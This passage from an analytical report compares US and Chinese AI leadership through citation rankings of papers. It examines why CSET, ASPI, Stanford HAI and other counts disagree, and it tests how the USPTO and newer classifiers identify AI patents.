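| CSET, high-impact study | Top 5 percent | 2019 (parity) |
| Murdick and colleagues | Top 1 percent | 2018 |

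In the CSET studies, China passed the United States in the top 1 percent of AI papers before it drew level in the top 5 percent. If the studies differed only in the citation cutoff, the order should have been the reverse, so other choices must have moved the dates by at least a year. The study of the top 5 percent found AI papers through citation clusters, while the update on the top 10 percent used a classifier and full counting. CSET's later work also ranked papers within a subject such as computer science, rather than only among AI papers. If AI papers are cited more than other computer science papers, more than 5 percent of them will be in the top 5 percent of that subject.

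Some analysts use a fixed number of citations instead of a percentage. *A Bibliometric Analysis of Highly Cited Artificial Intelligence Publications* (Ho and Prieto-Gutierrez, 2024) covers articles from 1991 to 2022 with at least 100 citations. The United States contributed to 45 percent of them and China to 16 percent. A fixed threshold favours older articles, which have had longer to reach it, and so favours the United States.

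The abbreviation "AI" also brought in many unrelated articles. Ho and Prieto-Gutierrez excluded many of its other meanings, but 35 of the articles came from *Theriogenology*, a journal of animal reproduction, and 33 from the *Journal of Dairy Science*, compared with 39 from the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. The author with the most articles was B.L. Bassler, a biologist who studies how bacteria signal to one another, partly through a molecule called AI-2. The American lead in this count is therefore weak evidence about which country leads in top AI research.

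A similar dispute exists about science as a whole. In *A discussion of measuring the top-1% most-highly cited publications*, Wagner, Zhang and Leydesdorff (2022) found that China passed the United States in relative participation in the top 1 percent of most-cited papers in 2019, even though Western agencies kept reporting that the quality of Chinese research lagged. They attributed the difference mainly to field normalisation, which compares a paper's citations with the average for its discipline. They argued that a few heavily cited papers distort these averages, and that the borders between disciplines are less exact than the calculation implies. They used a simpler baseline, which expects 1 percent of any set of papers to be in the top 1 percent.

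Papers in some subfields of AI attract more citations than papers in others. Neither AI2 nor Murdick and colleagues adjusted for this, so their totals partly reflect which subfields each country worked in.

### Vision, robotics and language

Murdick and colleagues repeated their count for three branches of AI, again using the top 1 percent by citations.

| Subject | China passes the European Union | China passes the United States |
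|---|---|---|
| All AI | 2015 | 2018 |
| Computer vision | 2014 | 2017 |
| Robotics | 2017 | 2019 |
| Natural language processing | 2019 | Not by 2019 |

The 2019 dates are the least secure, since some of that year's papers were only weeks old when CSET collected the citations.

A country can lead in total top AI papers but trail badly in one branch of the field, because branches with more papers count for more in the total. Suppose a year has 60 top papers on vision and 20 on language. China has 30 of the vision papers and 4 of the language papers, and the United States has 20 and 10. China leads 34 to 30 overall, but the United States has two and a half times as many language papers as China.

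The real branches of AI are just as unequal in size. About 32 percent of AI research from 2017 to 2022 was in computer vision and 11 percent in natural language processing, according to CSET data reported by OODA Loop, a technology and security news site. Stanford HAI, which counts differently, found a narrower gap for 2024, with about 118,000 papers in vision and 53,000 in language.

A policymaker who looked only at the total in 2020 would have seen China ahead in top AI papers since 2018. The separate figures for language would have shown an American lead in the branch that was about to matter most, because it led to the large language models behind ChatGPT and its rivals. CSET's study of the top 5 percent, with data that end in 2019, found a similar pattern. The research clusters with an unusually large share of top American papers included transformers and deep reinforcement learning,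 in which a program learns by trial and reward. China stood out in clusters that included general-purpose vision research and applications to surveillance and industry.

Murdick and colleagues used language as an example of how branches of AI differ, and they did not predict that it would become more important than vision. Someone in 2020 could reasonably have expected vision to matter more, since it had the larger literature and obvious uses in cars, factories and policing. If vision had produced the decade's defining products, the same table would now look like an early sign of Chinese dominance. The figures showed only that the United States was stronger in language research and China in vision, and nobody could tell from citations which field would become more important.

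Chinese companies soon entered the field despite the American lead in language papers. Alibaba released 11 notable models of all kinds in 2025, one fewer than Google, according to Stanford HAI.

### The 100 most-cited papers

The newest figures, from Stanford HAI, cover the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year. In 2024 that was about 0.04 percent of the AI papers Stanford HAI counted, a much smaller group than the top 1 percent.

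| Year | United States | China | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 64 | 33 | 31 |
| 2022 | 58 | 34 | 24 |
| 2023 | 50 | 34 | 16 |
| 2024 | 46 | 41 | 5 |

A straight line through the four gaps would put China ahead in 2025, the year AI2 projected for the top 1 percent. This is probably a coincidence, because the two studies use different databases, definitions and cutoffs. The numbers are also small enough to change sharply from year to year, as when Australia went from 2 papers in 2023 to 14 in 2024. The 2024 list can still change as its papers collect more citations.

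The American lead in 2024 also depends on whether Hong Kong is counted as part of China. Stanford HAI counts Hong Kong separately and credits it with 15 of the year's top 100 papers, whereas Cady and Etzioni counted institutions with .hk addresses as Chinese. Some of the 15 papers probably also have authors in mainland China and, under full counting, are already among its 41. If at least six do not, combining Hong Kong with the mainland would put China ahead of the United States.

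## Two think tanks, one period, opposite leaders in machine learning

The studies that gave different crossover years are hard to compare because they also covered different periods and used different citation cutoffs. Two later counts are easier to compare, since both cover papers from 2018 to 2022 and include only those above the 90th citation percentile. Yet a different country leads in each count for machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data.

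One count comes from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank the Australian government set up in 2001. *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (Gaida, Wong-Leung and colleagues, 2023) introduced the institute's ranking of countries by research in important technologies. The US State Department helped pay for the first version, according to ASPI's *Funding & Team* (2026). CSET then applied similar methods, with four differences, to its own data for two of ASPI's technologies.

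| | ASPI | CSET |
|---|---|---|
| Database | Web of Science | CSET's merged database |
| How it finds papers | Keywords in titles and abstracts | Field-of-study scores |
| Credit for joint papers | Fractional counting | Full counting |
| Citation percentile computed among | Papers on the same technology | Papers in the same subject |
| Leader in machine learning | China | United States |
| Leader in language processing | About level | United States |

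For the same five years, CSET found that China had more highly cited papers in AI as a whole, even though the United States led in both of the branches CSET checked. China's strength in computer vision may explain part of this difference. CSET also identified papers differently, using its classifier for AI as a whole and field scores for the branches, so the branches are not simply parts of the total.

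### How ASPI counts

ASPI searches Web of Science for journal and conference papers on each technology, then keeps the most-cited 10 percent from each year. Under its version of fractional counting, an author who lists more than one institution splits their share of the credit between them. On a paper with five authors, each author has 20 percent of the credit, so an author with two institutions gives 10 percent to each.

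*ASPI's two-decade Critical Technology Tracker* (Wong Leung, Robin and Cave, 2024) gives the most extensive account of the method. It extended the data back to 2003 and covered 6.8 million papers. ASPI does not publish its search terms, because it fears that countries or institutions could use them to manipulate later rankings. ASPI says it tries to remove irrelevant papers, such as those that use "microsatellite" to mean a repeating stretch of DNA rather than a small satellite. But outsiders cannot measure the precision or recall of its searches, or see which borderline terms it accepted.

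The machine learning search is broad. It returned 953,699 papers from 2003 to 2023, more than ten times as many as the language processing search and more than the search for any of the other 63 technologies except nanoscale materials. The results probably include many papers that use machine learning as a tool in other subjects, such as medicine or engineering.

For 2019 to 2023, one year later than the period CSET examined, ASPI found that China had 36.5 percent of highly cited machine learning research and the United States had 15.4 percent. In language processing, by contrast, the United States led narrowly, with 24.8 percent to China's 24.1 percent.

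### What each difference could do

CSET's database includes two large groups of papers that Web of Science mostly lacks. The first, Chinese-language papers from CNKI, raises China's total output but probably adds little to its count of highly cited papers. In ASPI's data, papers in Chinese make up 0.76 percent of the total and only 0.02 percent of the highly cited group. The second group comes from arXiv, where American authors are much more common than Chinese ones. The change of database therefore probably helped the United States.

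The search method probably also favoured China. A keyword search can pick up a factory-inspection paper that mentions machine learning in its abstract, while field scores may place that paper in another subject. CSET's earlier work found that China stood out in industrial and surveillance applications, so a broad search is likely to raise its share. Keywords also favoured China when four methods were compared on CSET's data, but that was probably because of Chinese-language text. Since 98 percent of ASPI's papers are in English, that result may not apply to them.

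Full counting also favours the United States, whose researchers write more of their papers with foreigners, but the counting rule alone could not have reversed a lead as large as China's in machine learning. Even if every highly cited American paper in the field had foreign co-authors who took half the credit, full counting would double the American share from 15.4 to 30.8 percent, still below China's 36.5 percent.

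In language processing, full counting could easily turn a virtual tie into a small American lead with no change in the papers. Assuming that foreign co-authorship is as common as Liu and colleagues found, and that foreigners get half the credit on such papers, full counting would give the United States about 31 percent and China about 29 percent.

The percentile rule may have worked against the American result. ASPI always takes about a tenth of the machine learning papers, while CSET's ranking within a whole subject can include more, and looser cutoffs have generally raised China's share. But ASPI's rule also ranks machine learning papers about materials against those about algorithms, although authors in the two subjects may cite at very different rates. Nobody can tell which effect is larger without both sets of papers.

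CSET changed all four choices at once, so its comparison shows that together they can reverse the ranking, but not which of them did so. A third count, in *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (Min, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), offers a clue. One of the paper's comparisons also used Web of Science and covered AI papers from 2017 to 2021.

| Authors | Papers | Share in the most-cited tenth |
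|---|---|---|
| China without the United States | 107,112 | 17% |
| United States without China | 67,988 | 23.7% |
| Both countries | 28,428 | 28.5% |

Under full counting, these figures come to about 26,300 highly cited papers for China and 24,200 for the United States, a ratio of 1.1. ASPI's ratio in machine learning was 2.4. Since both used Web of Science, the gap between the ratios must come from the subject, the years or one of the other three choices. This suggests, though only indirectly, that the database need not be the main reason ASPI and CSET disagree.

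### From a research lead to a "monopoly risk"

ASPI also rates each technology for "technology monopoly risk", its term for how far expertise is concentrated in one country. ASPI's *Methodology* sets two conditions for each level, and a technology must meet both:

- high risk: the leading country has at least three times the highly cited research of its nearest rival, and at least eight of the world's top ten institutions
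- medium risk: at least twice the research of the nearest rival, and at least five of the top ten institutions
- low risk: everything else

A country with 3.5 times its rival's output but only four of the top ten institutions would rate as low risk. Machine learning rated as medium risk for 2019 to 2023 because China had nine of the top ten institutions but only 2.4 times the American output.

ASPI has updated the tracker several times, and China has gained ground each time.

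| Papers from | Technologies | China first | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2007 | 64 | 3 | – |
| 2018–2022 | 64 | 52 | 14 |
| 2019–2023 | 64 | 57 | 24 |
| 2020–2024 | 74 | 66 | 33 |
| 2021–2025 | 74 | 69 | 41 |

*ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (2025), an article on ASPI's commentary site, The Strategist, gave the count of 66 in December 2025. Most of the rise from 57 came from ten technologies that ASPI had added to its list, eight of which China led. On the original 64, China led in 58, one more than before.

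Two of the additions, computer vision and generative AI, were placed in the high-risk group immediately, with China in the lead. In the same update, the United States still narrowly led in language processing. Research on large language models belongs to both generative AI and language processing, so it could support a claim of Chinese dominance or of American leadership, depending on the category a reader looked up. Generative AI also includes programs that make images, which may account for some of the difference.

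The Strategist's *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* describes the 2026 update, which put China first in language processing too and moved machine learning from medium to high risk. The article presents such changes as "the hardening of advantages", but a rating changes as soon as a country crosses a fixed threshold. Under the same assumptions about foreign co-authors as before, a lead of exactly 3 under fractional counting becomes about 2.8 under full counting, so a technology just over the threshold would fall back to medium.

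The ratings also depend on how ASPI groups countries and institutions. Wong Leung and colleagues note that treating the European Union as one country can change a rating, because the EU may then become the nearest rival. In 2024 ASPI split the University of California into its separate campuses, which makes it harder for an American institution to reach the top ten. But ASPI counts the roughly 113 institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as one institution, so China gets one place where it might otherwise have had several.

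As a check, ASPI also calculates each country's H-index, the largest number *h* such that the country has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. If the two measures put different countries first, ASPI considers the race too close to call. This is a sensible way to catch narrow leads. But both measures use the same searches and the same database, so an error in either could affect both measures without making them disagree.

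### Citations from home

Soon after the first report came out, Zhang (2023), a researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, objected that ASPI had equated research output with the ability to innovate. She wrote that industry had turned less than 4 percent of the research from Chinese universities into practical capability. She also argued that ASPI's citation counts measured quality poorly, because large organisations gain when their own researchers cite one another. She said other methods, such as looking at which papers authors cite together, put the United States far ahead in many fields, but she gave no figures.

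Citations between compatriots matter more for national rankings than self-citation, where authors cite their own work. ASPI accepts that professional networks can raise citation counts, an effect it calls "clubbing". It gives this as one reason for using Web of Science, whose editors select journals strictly. It deliberately left out the Chinese and Russian citation databases.

That precaution excludes citations from many domestic journals, but Chinese researchers also cite one another in the international journals that Web of Science covers. Min and colleagues examined 712,878 AI papers from 2000 to 2019 and found that Chinese papers drew at most half of their citations from abroad, while American papers drew more than half. They thought this might reflect the papers' readership more than their quality.

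A country with many researchers will naturally supply many of its own citations, so a high home share does not prove bias. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025) separated the two in *Paper tiger?*, a study of 3.75 million articles from 461 leading English-language journals. The articles came from 20 fields of science between 2000 and 2021, and the citations, about 202 million of them, came from anywhere in Web of Science. If nobody preferred compatriots, a country that writes 15 percent of the world's papers should supply about 15 percent of the citations to its own work. Home bias is the excess over that share:

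home bias = share of citations from home − share of the world's papers

Their correction cuts a country's home citations to the expected level and leaves the foreign ones alone. It simplifies to:

adjusted citations = citations × (1 − home bias)

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Citations from home | 57.2% | 37.1% |
| Share of the world's papers | 14.9% | 21.2% |
| Home bias, in percentage points | 42.3 | 15.9 |
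| Citations received | 16.9 million | 81 million |
| Adjusted citations | about 9.8 million | about 68 million |

China fell from second place to fourth, behind the United Kingdom and Germany. Its home bias was the largest of any country in 18 of the 20 fields, and had grown from 28.5 points for articles published in 2000. Distance and language did not explain it. China's trade showed no similar pattern, so Qiu and colleagues suspected a cause in the Chinese research system, such as pressure to cite colleagues who influence promotions and grants, but they did not test that explanation.

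If the same discounts are applied to ASPI's shares for 2019 to 2023, China still leads in machine learning, but its share falls from 2.4 times the American share to roughly 1.6 times. The tie in language processing becomes an American lead of about 1.5 to 1. These estimates are crude because ASPI counts papers above a citation cutoff, and some would stay above it even after losing many citations. Qiu and colleagues also studied journals, whereas much AI research appears at conferences.

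Their correction may also discount China's citations too heavily. It treats every excess home citation as worthless, but a paper's home share can also be high because foreigners cite it too little. Suppose a paper would normally receive 50 citations from home and 50 from abroad. If foreigners overlook it and cite it only 36 times, its home share rises to 58 percent even though the number of home citations hasn't changed.

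There is evidence of such neglect in chemistry. In *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese Scientific Giants?*, the same three economists found that American researchers cited Chinese articles 28 percent less than articles from other countries, after controlling for quality. But *Paper tiger?* found that in countries with a strong home bias, home citations were less closely related in topic to the articles they cited, which suggests that some home citations are made out of courtesy or strategy. The two findings are compatible, and China's true position probably lies between the raw and the adjusted figures.

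Neither ASPI nor CSET corrected for home bias, so it does not by itself explain why they disagreed. CSET found an American lead in machine learning even though it counted Chinese researchers' citations of one another.

### Does a lead in papers come before a lead in technology?

ASPI's reply to critics such as Zhang is that the tracker measures research performance, which ASPI treats as a leading indicator of future capability, and does not claim to show who has the best technology today. ASPI's *AUKUS relevant technologies* (2023) adds that some countries lead in research because they are trying to catch up.

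Aircraft engines are the clearest example. China passed the United States in yearly highly cited research on advanced engines in 2011. From 2019 to 2023 it produced 63 percent of the world total, nine times its nearest rival's share, and had all ten top institutions. Yet in *China leads research in 90% of crucial technologies*, the journalist Xiaoying You (2025) quoted the technology analyst David Lin, who said Chinese engines "have yet to match" the best American and European ones in performance, reliability or durability. Lin works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American non-profit that helped fund the tracker.

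Patents suggest that China may be gaining some capability in advanced engines. The United States led in yearly patent filings until 2019, but by 2022 China led in active patent families. Still, if research precedes capability in this field, it does so by well over a decade.

Batteries fit ASPI's claim better. China passed the United States in highly cited battery research in 2013 and made 77 percent of the world's electric batteries in 2022. But the Chinese government decided to build an electric car industry more than 20 years ago and reportedly spent $29 billion on subsidies and tax incentives between 2009 and 2022. The same policy could have produced both the papers and the factories. In solar power, research and manufacturing grew at about the same time, so counting papers would have given little advance warning of the growth in manufacturing.

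The two cases are also a problem for the monopoly rating. Both technologies rated as high risk, and China's research lead over its nearest rival was larger in aircraft engines (9.0 times) than in batteries (6.6 times), but China dominates production only in batteries.

Wong Leung and colleagues use Taiwan to argue that research can take a long time to bring benefits. Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the world's advanced chips but ranked only seventh in chip research from 2019 to 2023, after ranking third from 2003 to 2007 and second for the next three years. A delay of about 15 years would fit Taiwan's chips but not drones. American institutions produced more than 80 percent of highly cited drone research in 2003, but two decades later China made 90 percent of the commercial drones used in the United States.

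These examples come mostly from ASPI's own report and are too few to measure how often the indicator works, but they do show a weakness in using it to forecast. ASPI does not fix the length of the delay in advance, and it accepts that a large research lead can mean either strength or an effort to catch up, so almost any outcome can be made to fit. A proper test would take the leaders of 2003 to 2007 in all 64 technologies, choose a delay and a measure of capability for each, and count how many predictions came true.

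Such a test is harder because ASPI's data leave out classified work and research that companies keep to themselves. Wong Leung and colleagues think American work in some sensitive fields may have moved out of public view earlier than China's. A fall in the American share can therefore mean that Americans are doing less research or that they are publishing less of it.

In AI, the indicator pointed to different countries depending on the category of research. By ASPI's count, the United States led in language processing through the 2000s and 2010s, and the 2024 report cited GPT-4, a language model from the American company OpenAI, as evidence of American strength. In that category, the lead in papers came before the lead in products. But ASPI dates China's lead in yearly machine learning research to 2017, before the large language models that made the field famous. Those models are products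 of machine learning as much as of language processing, so a forecast based on the broader category would have favoured China.

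## Four ways of finding AI patents, and how well they are tested

As with papers, anyone who uses patents to judge which country leads in invention must first decide which ones are about AI. Patent offices give each patent codes for the technologies it covers, but neither the American nor the Chinese office has an official category for AI.

In *Measuring artificial intelligence*, Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2024) compared four ways of identifying AI patents, using US patents granted from 1990 to 2019. The smallest resulting set had 54,145 patents and the largest had 595,047.

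### Four methods, one set of patents

The keyword search looks for terms related to neural networks, robotics and language processing. The science method counts a patent as AI if it cites AI research, including conference papers, regardless of the patent's own wording. The third method, from WIPO, combines search terms with classification codes for computing. The fourth, from the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), uses a group of trained models to classify patents by their text and citations.

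| Method | AI patents found | Growth, 2000–09 | Growth, 2010–19 | From US applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 54,145 | 39% | 377% | 62% |
| Citations to AI science | 178,004 | 132% | 91% | 75% |
| WIPO codes and terms | 158,652 | 121% | 302% | 65% |
| USPTO models | 595,047 | 116% | 107% | 72% |

Together the four methods found about 732,000 patents, of which 10,062, or 1.37 percent, appeared in all four sets. Some of this disagreement is unavoidable because the sets differ so much in size. Even if every patent in the keyword set, the smallest, had appeared in the other three, the overlap would have been only 7.4 percent. A fairer measure is the share of the smallest set that appeared in all the others, which was 19 percent. The same calculation gives 35 percent for the four ways of finding AI papers that Schoeberl and colleagues compared, so AI patents seem harder to identify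 consistently than AI papers.

The large USPTO set does not simply contain the others. It leaves out about 137,000 patents that at least one other method found.

The methods also produce different trends. Growth in AI patenting sped up sharply in the 2010s when measured with keywords or WIPO's method, but it slowed when measured with science citations and slowed slightly with the USPTO's models. In 2019 an analyst could have used US patents to tell a government either that AI invention was accelerating or that its fastest growth was over.

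Each method favours certain kinds of invention. Drug companies hold 17 percent of the patents in the science set and about 1 percent in each of the others, probably because biotechnology patents often grow out of academic research and cite it. In the WIPO set, 95 percent of patents fall under physics, the part of the classification that includes computing, because the method selects for it. The choice of method also affects a figure that matters for policy, the share of AI patents with public support. From 2010 to 2017, that share was 52 percent in the science set and 22 percent in the USPTO set.

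The American share varies by 13 percentage points between sets, while China's is 1 or 2 percent in all of them. These figures are a poor measure of China's inventive strength because they cover only patents granted in the United States, where American inventors are over-represented.

Hötte and colleagues did not try to determine which method was best, and overlap alone cannot show that. Researchers still use WIPO's mix of codes and terms partly because so many others have used it before. *Knowledge flows from science to AI technology*, which applies it to US patent applications from 2002 to 2021, describes it as widely recognised for its credibility. To find out how often a method is right, people have to read some patents and check whether it classified them correctly.

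### How the patent office builds its dataset

The USPTO has done some of that checking. It released its Artificial Intelligence Patent Dataset in 2021 and has since extended it to 15.4 million patents and published applications from 1976 to 2023. *The artificial intelligence patent dataset (AIPD) 2023 update* (Pairolero, Giczy and colleagues, 2025) explains how the dataset works.

The dataset divides AI into eight technologies: machine learning, computer vision, language processing, speech, knowledge processing, planning and control, AI hardware, and evolutionary computation, which improves solutions by imitating natural selection. Each technology has its own model, trained on two groups of examples.

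The patent office selected the positive examples, called seeds, with narrow searches, although some later papers describe them as patents that examiners labelled by hand. It combined keywords with codes from four classification systems and kept only the documents found through all four systems. People then checked the examples and found about 92 percent of them correct.

The negative examples, or anti-seeds, are patents far removed from the seeds. To find them, the patent office first gathers everything close to a seed:

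- other patents in the same patent family, meaning filings that protect the same invention
- patents that cite those patents or that they cite, along with their families
- patents with classification codes at least 50 times as common among seeds as among all patents

It then repeats the family and citation steps on the enlarged group. The anti-seeds are a random sample of whatever remains.

A model learns to tell the two groups apart using each patent's abstract and its claims, the statements that define what the patent protects. The first version also used citations. The model then gives every document in the collection a score between 0 and 1. A document counts as AI if any of the eight models gives it a score of 0.5 or more.

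Under this last rule, small errors add up. If each model wrongly accepts 1 percent of the documents unrelated to AI, and the models err independently, about 7.7 percent of those documents will end up in the dataset.

The method produces thousands of examples with little effort, but it leaves out the patents that are hardest to classify, such as one for a machine that adjusts itself using sensor data. Pairolero and colleagues note that many applications describe sending and processing data through programmable logic, and that it is difficult to say when this amounts to AI.

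The 2023 update replaced the original text model with a newer one trained on patents, and stopped using citations. It also added 1,147 documents from near the border between AI and other technologies, labelled by graduate students, along with documents labelled by patent examiners and some newer seeds.

### What the update's scores measure

After these changes, the old and new versions of the dataset differ on 55 percent of the 2.6 million documents from 1976 to 2020 that at least one of them labels as AI. To see which version was right more often, Pairolero and colleagues took 1,000 documents published in 2019 and had reviewers judge 229 disagreements. For AI as a whole, the new version had a precision of 68.18 percent and a recall of 78.95 percent, compared with 50 percent and 21.05 percent for the old one.

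All four figures come from the same 30 documents, on which the two classifiers disagreed. Exactly one classifier is right in each case, so the figures show only that the new version was right about 19 documents and the old one about 11. If the two were equally good, the new version would do at least this well by chance about one time in ten. All 229 judgements together are stronger evidence for the new version, favouring it by 135 to 94, although the old version did better on AI hardware, by 20 to 10.

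The 68 percent figure leaves out every document on which the versions agree, including the clearest cases, so it does not estimate the precision of the whole dataset.

A second review was less encouraging. Three reviewers each read 100 documents that only the new version had labelled as AI, and they judged the label correct for 38.67 percent of the 300. One reviewer accepted 59 percent and another only 20 percent. Random samples of 100 would rarely differ by that much, so the reviewers were almost certainly applying different standards. The new version added 1.1 million documents that the old one had rejected, and if the same share of these were correct, about 680,000 would be mistakes.

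The update probably overstates the number of AI patents. In most of the tests its recall is higher than its precision, which means it labels more patents as AI than there are. Pairolero and colleagues suggest raising the cutoff from 0.5 to about 0.86, the midpoint of two estimates. A cutoff of 0.81 best matches their preferred totals for 2000 to 2014, and 0.90 best matches those from 2017 on. If those totals are right, a single cutoff of 0.86 exaggerates growth, because it gives too few patents in the early years and too many in the later ones.

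Other datasets probably err in the opposite direction. CSET finds AI patents with codes and keywords, and Stanford HAI has used its data in the AI Index. For 2020, CSET counted just over 10,000 AI patents and about 65,000 applications worldwide, while the patent office's original models, with a cutoff that balanced precision and recall, found nearly 150,000 patents and applications in the United States alone. Pairolero and colleagues conclude that CSET's method misses many AI patents. But it works on patents from any country, while the USPTO dataset covers only American ones.

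### A classifier with 97 percent precision

Comparing the United States with China requires a method that works on both countries' patents. In April 2026, Fang, Gu and colleagues presented such a method in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, and it appeared far more accurate than the USPTO's. They took PatentSBERTa, a language model already trained on patent text, and trained it further on the USPTO's seeds and anti-seeds. They built a separate classifier for each of the eight technologies, using 80 percent of the examples for training and 20 percent for testing.

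They report a precision of 97.0 percent and a recall of 91.3 percent for the new classifier, compared with 40.5 and 37.5 percent for the patent office's model. If the two pairs of figures were comparable, the new classifier would have removed almost all the false positives and more than doubled the share of AI patents found.

Adding up Fang and colleagues' results for each technology gives a total of 2,465 test examples, of which 492 were AI. The classifiers labelled 463 examples as AI and were right about 449 of them. The classifiers found none of the six examples of evolutionary computation, a category the researchers dropped from the rest of their analysis. Without that category, recall would rise slightly to 92.4 percent.

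All of those test examples were seeds or anti-seeds, so the classifiers only had to separate patents that several search systems agreed were AI from patents chosen because they had no close connection to the first group. That is much easier than sorting a whole patent collection.

Islam Erana and Finlayson (2024), in *Automated Neural Patent Landscaping in the Small Data Regime*, measured this difference in difficulty. They trained a simple classifier on seeds and anti-seeds and used it to pick the patents it was least certain about. Students with research experience in AI labelled these patents, and after every ten labels the program updated itself and picked new ones. This produced 395 hard examples of AI patents and 754 of non-AI patents. The students agreed well with one another, so the labels were not arbitrary.

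They then trained and tested 16 models on equal numbers of easy and hard examples. Each F1 score below is the average of one score for recognising AI patents and another for recognising the rest. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

| Model | Easy examples | Hard examples |
|---|---|---|
| Design on which the USPTO based its models | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| USPTO's original design | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Best new model on easy examples | 0.93 | 0.64 |
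| Best new model on hard examples | 0.91 | 0.69 |

The first row shows why scores like 97 percent call for caution. The design's developers had reported F1 scores above 0.95 using seeds and anti-seeds. The hard examples account for only part of the drop, since the design also did worse on the easy examples here, perhaps because it had far fewer examples to learn from. But every model did worse on the hard examples than on the easy ones, and even the best was only moderately better than guessing. Islam Erana and Finlayson concluded that testing only on seeds and anti-seeds "gives a misleading view of model performance".

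The hard examples are a severe test because the researchers chose them for being difficult. Most patents in a real collection are clearly about AI or clearly not, so the accuracy of Fang and colleagues' classifier on all patents should lie somewhere between the two extremes. But the classifier wasn't trained on any hard examples, so there is little reason to expect it to handle them better than models that were.

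Some loss of precision is likely even without hard cases. On the easy test, the seven classifiers that Fang and colleagues kept wrongly accepted an average of 0.7 percent of the negative examples. A patent counts as AI if any of the seven accepts it, so if their mistakes were independent, about 5 percent of non-AI patents would get through. If 11 percent of all patents are really AI, the precision of the combined set would be about 70 percent. The loss would be smaller if the classifiers tended to wrongly accept the same patents.

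### Where the 40.5 percent comes from

The patent office's low scores come from a different and much harder test. To evaluate its original models, it asked examiners who specialise in AI to label 800 documents. The scores of 40.5 and 37.5 percent are for 368 of these documents, which were randomly sampled from outside the seeds and anti-seeds.

Fang and colleagues' figures confirm this. They report an accuracy of 87.23 percent for the USPTO model. In a sample of 368, that accuracy is consistent with 15 AI patents correctly found, 22 false positives and 25 AI patents missed. These counts also give exactly the reported precision (15 of 37) and recall (15 of 40). Fang and colleagues therefore compare a new model's results on easy examples with an old model's results on a random sample. They also use the 2021 models, which the 2023 update had already replaced.

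The precision estimate is also uncertain because it is based on only 37 documents. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 57 percent.

Pairolero and colleagues report that the examiners themselves had a precision of 34.8 percent and a recall of 81.6 percent on the random sample, which puts the 40.5 percent in perspective. The examiners found far more of the AI patents than the models did, but a smaller share of their AI labels were correct. By the formula for reported counts, the examiners would have overcounted AI patents by a factor of 2.3, while the models came within 8 percent of the right total. If specialists disagree this much about what counts as AI, no classifier is likely to reach 97 percent precision on such a sample.

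Running the new classifier on the 368 documents would give a fair comparison. The same test would no longer be valid for the updated USPTO models, because Pairolero and colleagues trained them on those documents.

Fang and colleagues also say that the 2023 update does not report its performance on a test set, which is true only in a narrow sense. Pairolero and colleagues trained each model five times on 80 percent of their examples and reported how it did on the other 20 percent. They used the same results to decide how long to train the models, which slightly inflates the scores, and they give no combined score for AI as a whole. But they do report scores for each technology, and these make the gap look much smaller than 97 against 40.5.

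| Technology | F1, Fang and colleagues | F1, USPTO 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Language processing | 0.969 | 0.929 |
| Machine learning | 0.978 | 0.865 |
| Speech | 0.988 | 0.845 |
| AI hardware | 0.897 | 0.811 |
| Computer vision | 0.953 | 0.776 |
| Planning and control | 0.961 | 0.686 |
| Knowledge processing | 0.963 | 0.648 |

Even this comparison favours the new classifier, because the USPTO's examples include the students' borderline cases and the examiners' random sample. They also contain a smaller share of AI patents, about 7 percent for machine learning compared with 20 percent in Fang and colleagues' test. A classifier that finds 95 percent of AI patents and wrongly accepts 1 percent of the rest would have a precision of 96 percent on a set with 20 percent AI patents, but only 88 percent on a set with 7 percent.

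The new classifier may still be better, because it uses a more modern language model than the 2021 version did, and Islam Erana and Finlayson found that this kind of change helps. Its total is also plausible, since it labels about 11 percent of US patents since 1976 as AI, the same share as in the examiners' random sample. The 2023 update labels about 17 percent of documents up to 2020 as AI at its standard cutoff. But a plausible total is weak evidence of accuracy, because patents wrongly labeled as AI can offset AI patents the classifier missed.

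Improving the training labels may help more than trying another model. In *Data and methods for identifying artificial intelligence-related patents*, Wu, Min and colleagues used classification codes to clean up their training examples, drawing on methods for learning when only some of the positive cases are known. They too report large weaknesses in the standard methods and better results than the USPTO's.

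### Checking the classifier with citations and vocabulary

In addition to using test scores, Fang and colleagues checked their classifier by dividing US patents into those that both it and the USPTO's classifier labelled as AI, those that only one did, and those that neither did. They treated the patents labelled by both as the most certain AI patents. If their classifier was finding real AI patents that the USPTO's had missed, the patents that only theirs labelled as AI should resemble that group.

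They first looked at citations. For any two groups A and B, they calculated:

citation preference of A for B = B's share of A's citations to patents outside A ÷ B's share of all patents outside A

If B makes up 10 percent of the patents outside A but receives 30 percent of A's outside citations, the preference is 3. Random citation would give a preference of 1. Fang and colleagues averaged the preferences in both directions. In all seven technologies, patents that only their classifier accepted had closer ties to the agreed AI patents than patents that only the USPTO accepted did. In most of the technologies, the patents that only their classifier accepted also had weaker ties to the patents that both had rejected.

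They then compared vocabulary, giving less weight to legal phrases and other wording common in patents that both classifiers had rejected. Their own additions were again closer to the agreed group, except in language processing.

The citation check is stronger than the vocabulary check, which compares the same abstracts and claims that the classifier used to make its decisions. The classifier does not use citations, but the citation check is still not fully independent of it. The anti-seeds are patents with no close citation links to the seeds, so a classifier that learns to recognise them will tend to reject patents with few citation links to core AI.

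Patents also do better on both checks if they resemble the core of the field. A patent that uses machine learning to control a brewery may mostly cite brewing patents and use brewing terms. It would then look like a mistake on both checks, even though it meets the USPTO's definition of AI. That definition covers any invention whose abstract or claims describe using one of the eight technologies. It is so broad that it includes a device that cools a computer processor using rules based on fuzzy logic, which Fang and colleagues give as an example of planning and control.

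### From American to Chinese patents

The classifier was trained only on American patents. Fang and colleagues applied it to 5.4 million patents that China granted between 2010 and 2023, which was possible because their data include abstracts and claims in English.

They then repeated the two checks by comparing Chinese patents with American ones. Chinese patents that the classifier labelled as AI cited American AI patents much more than other Chinese patents did, and several times more in machine learning, language processing and speech. Their vocabulary was also closer to that of American AI patents. This is good evidence that the classifier's labels are meaningful for Chinese patents.

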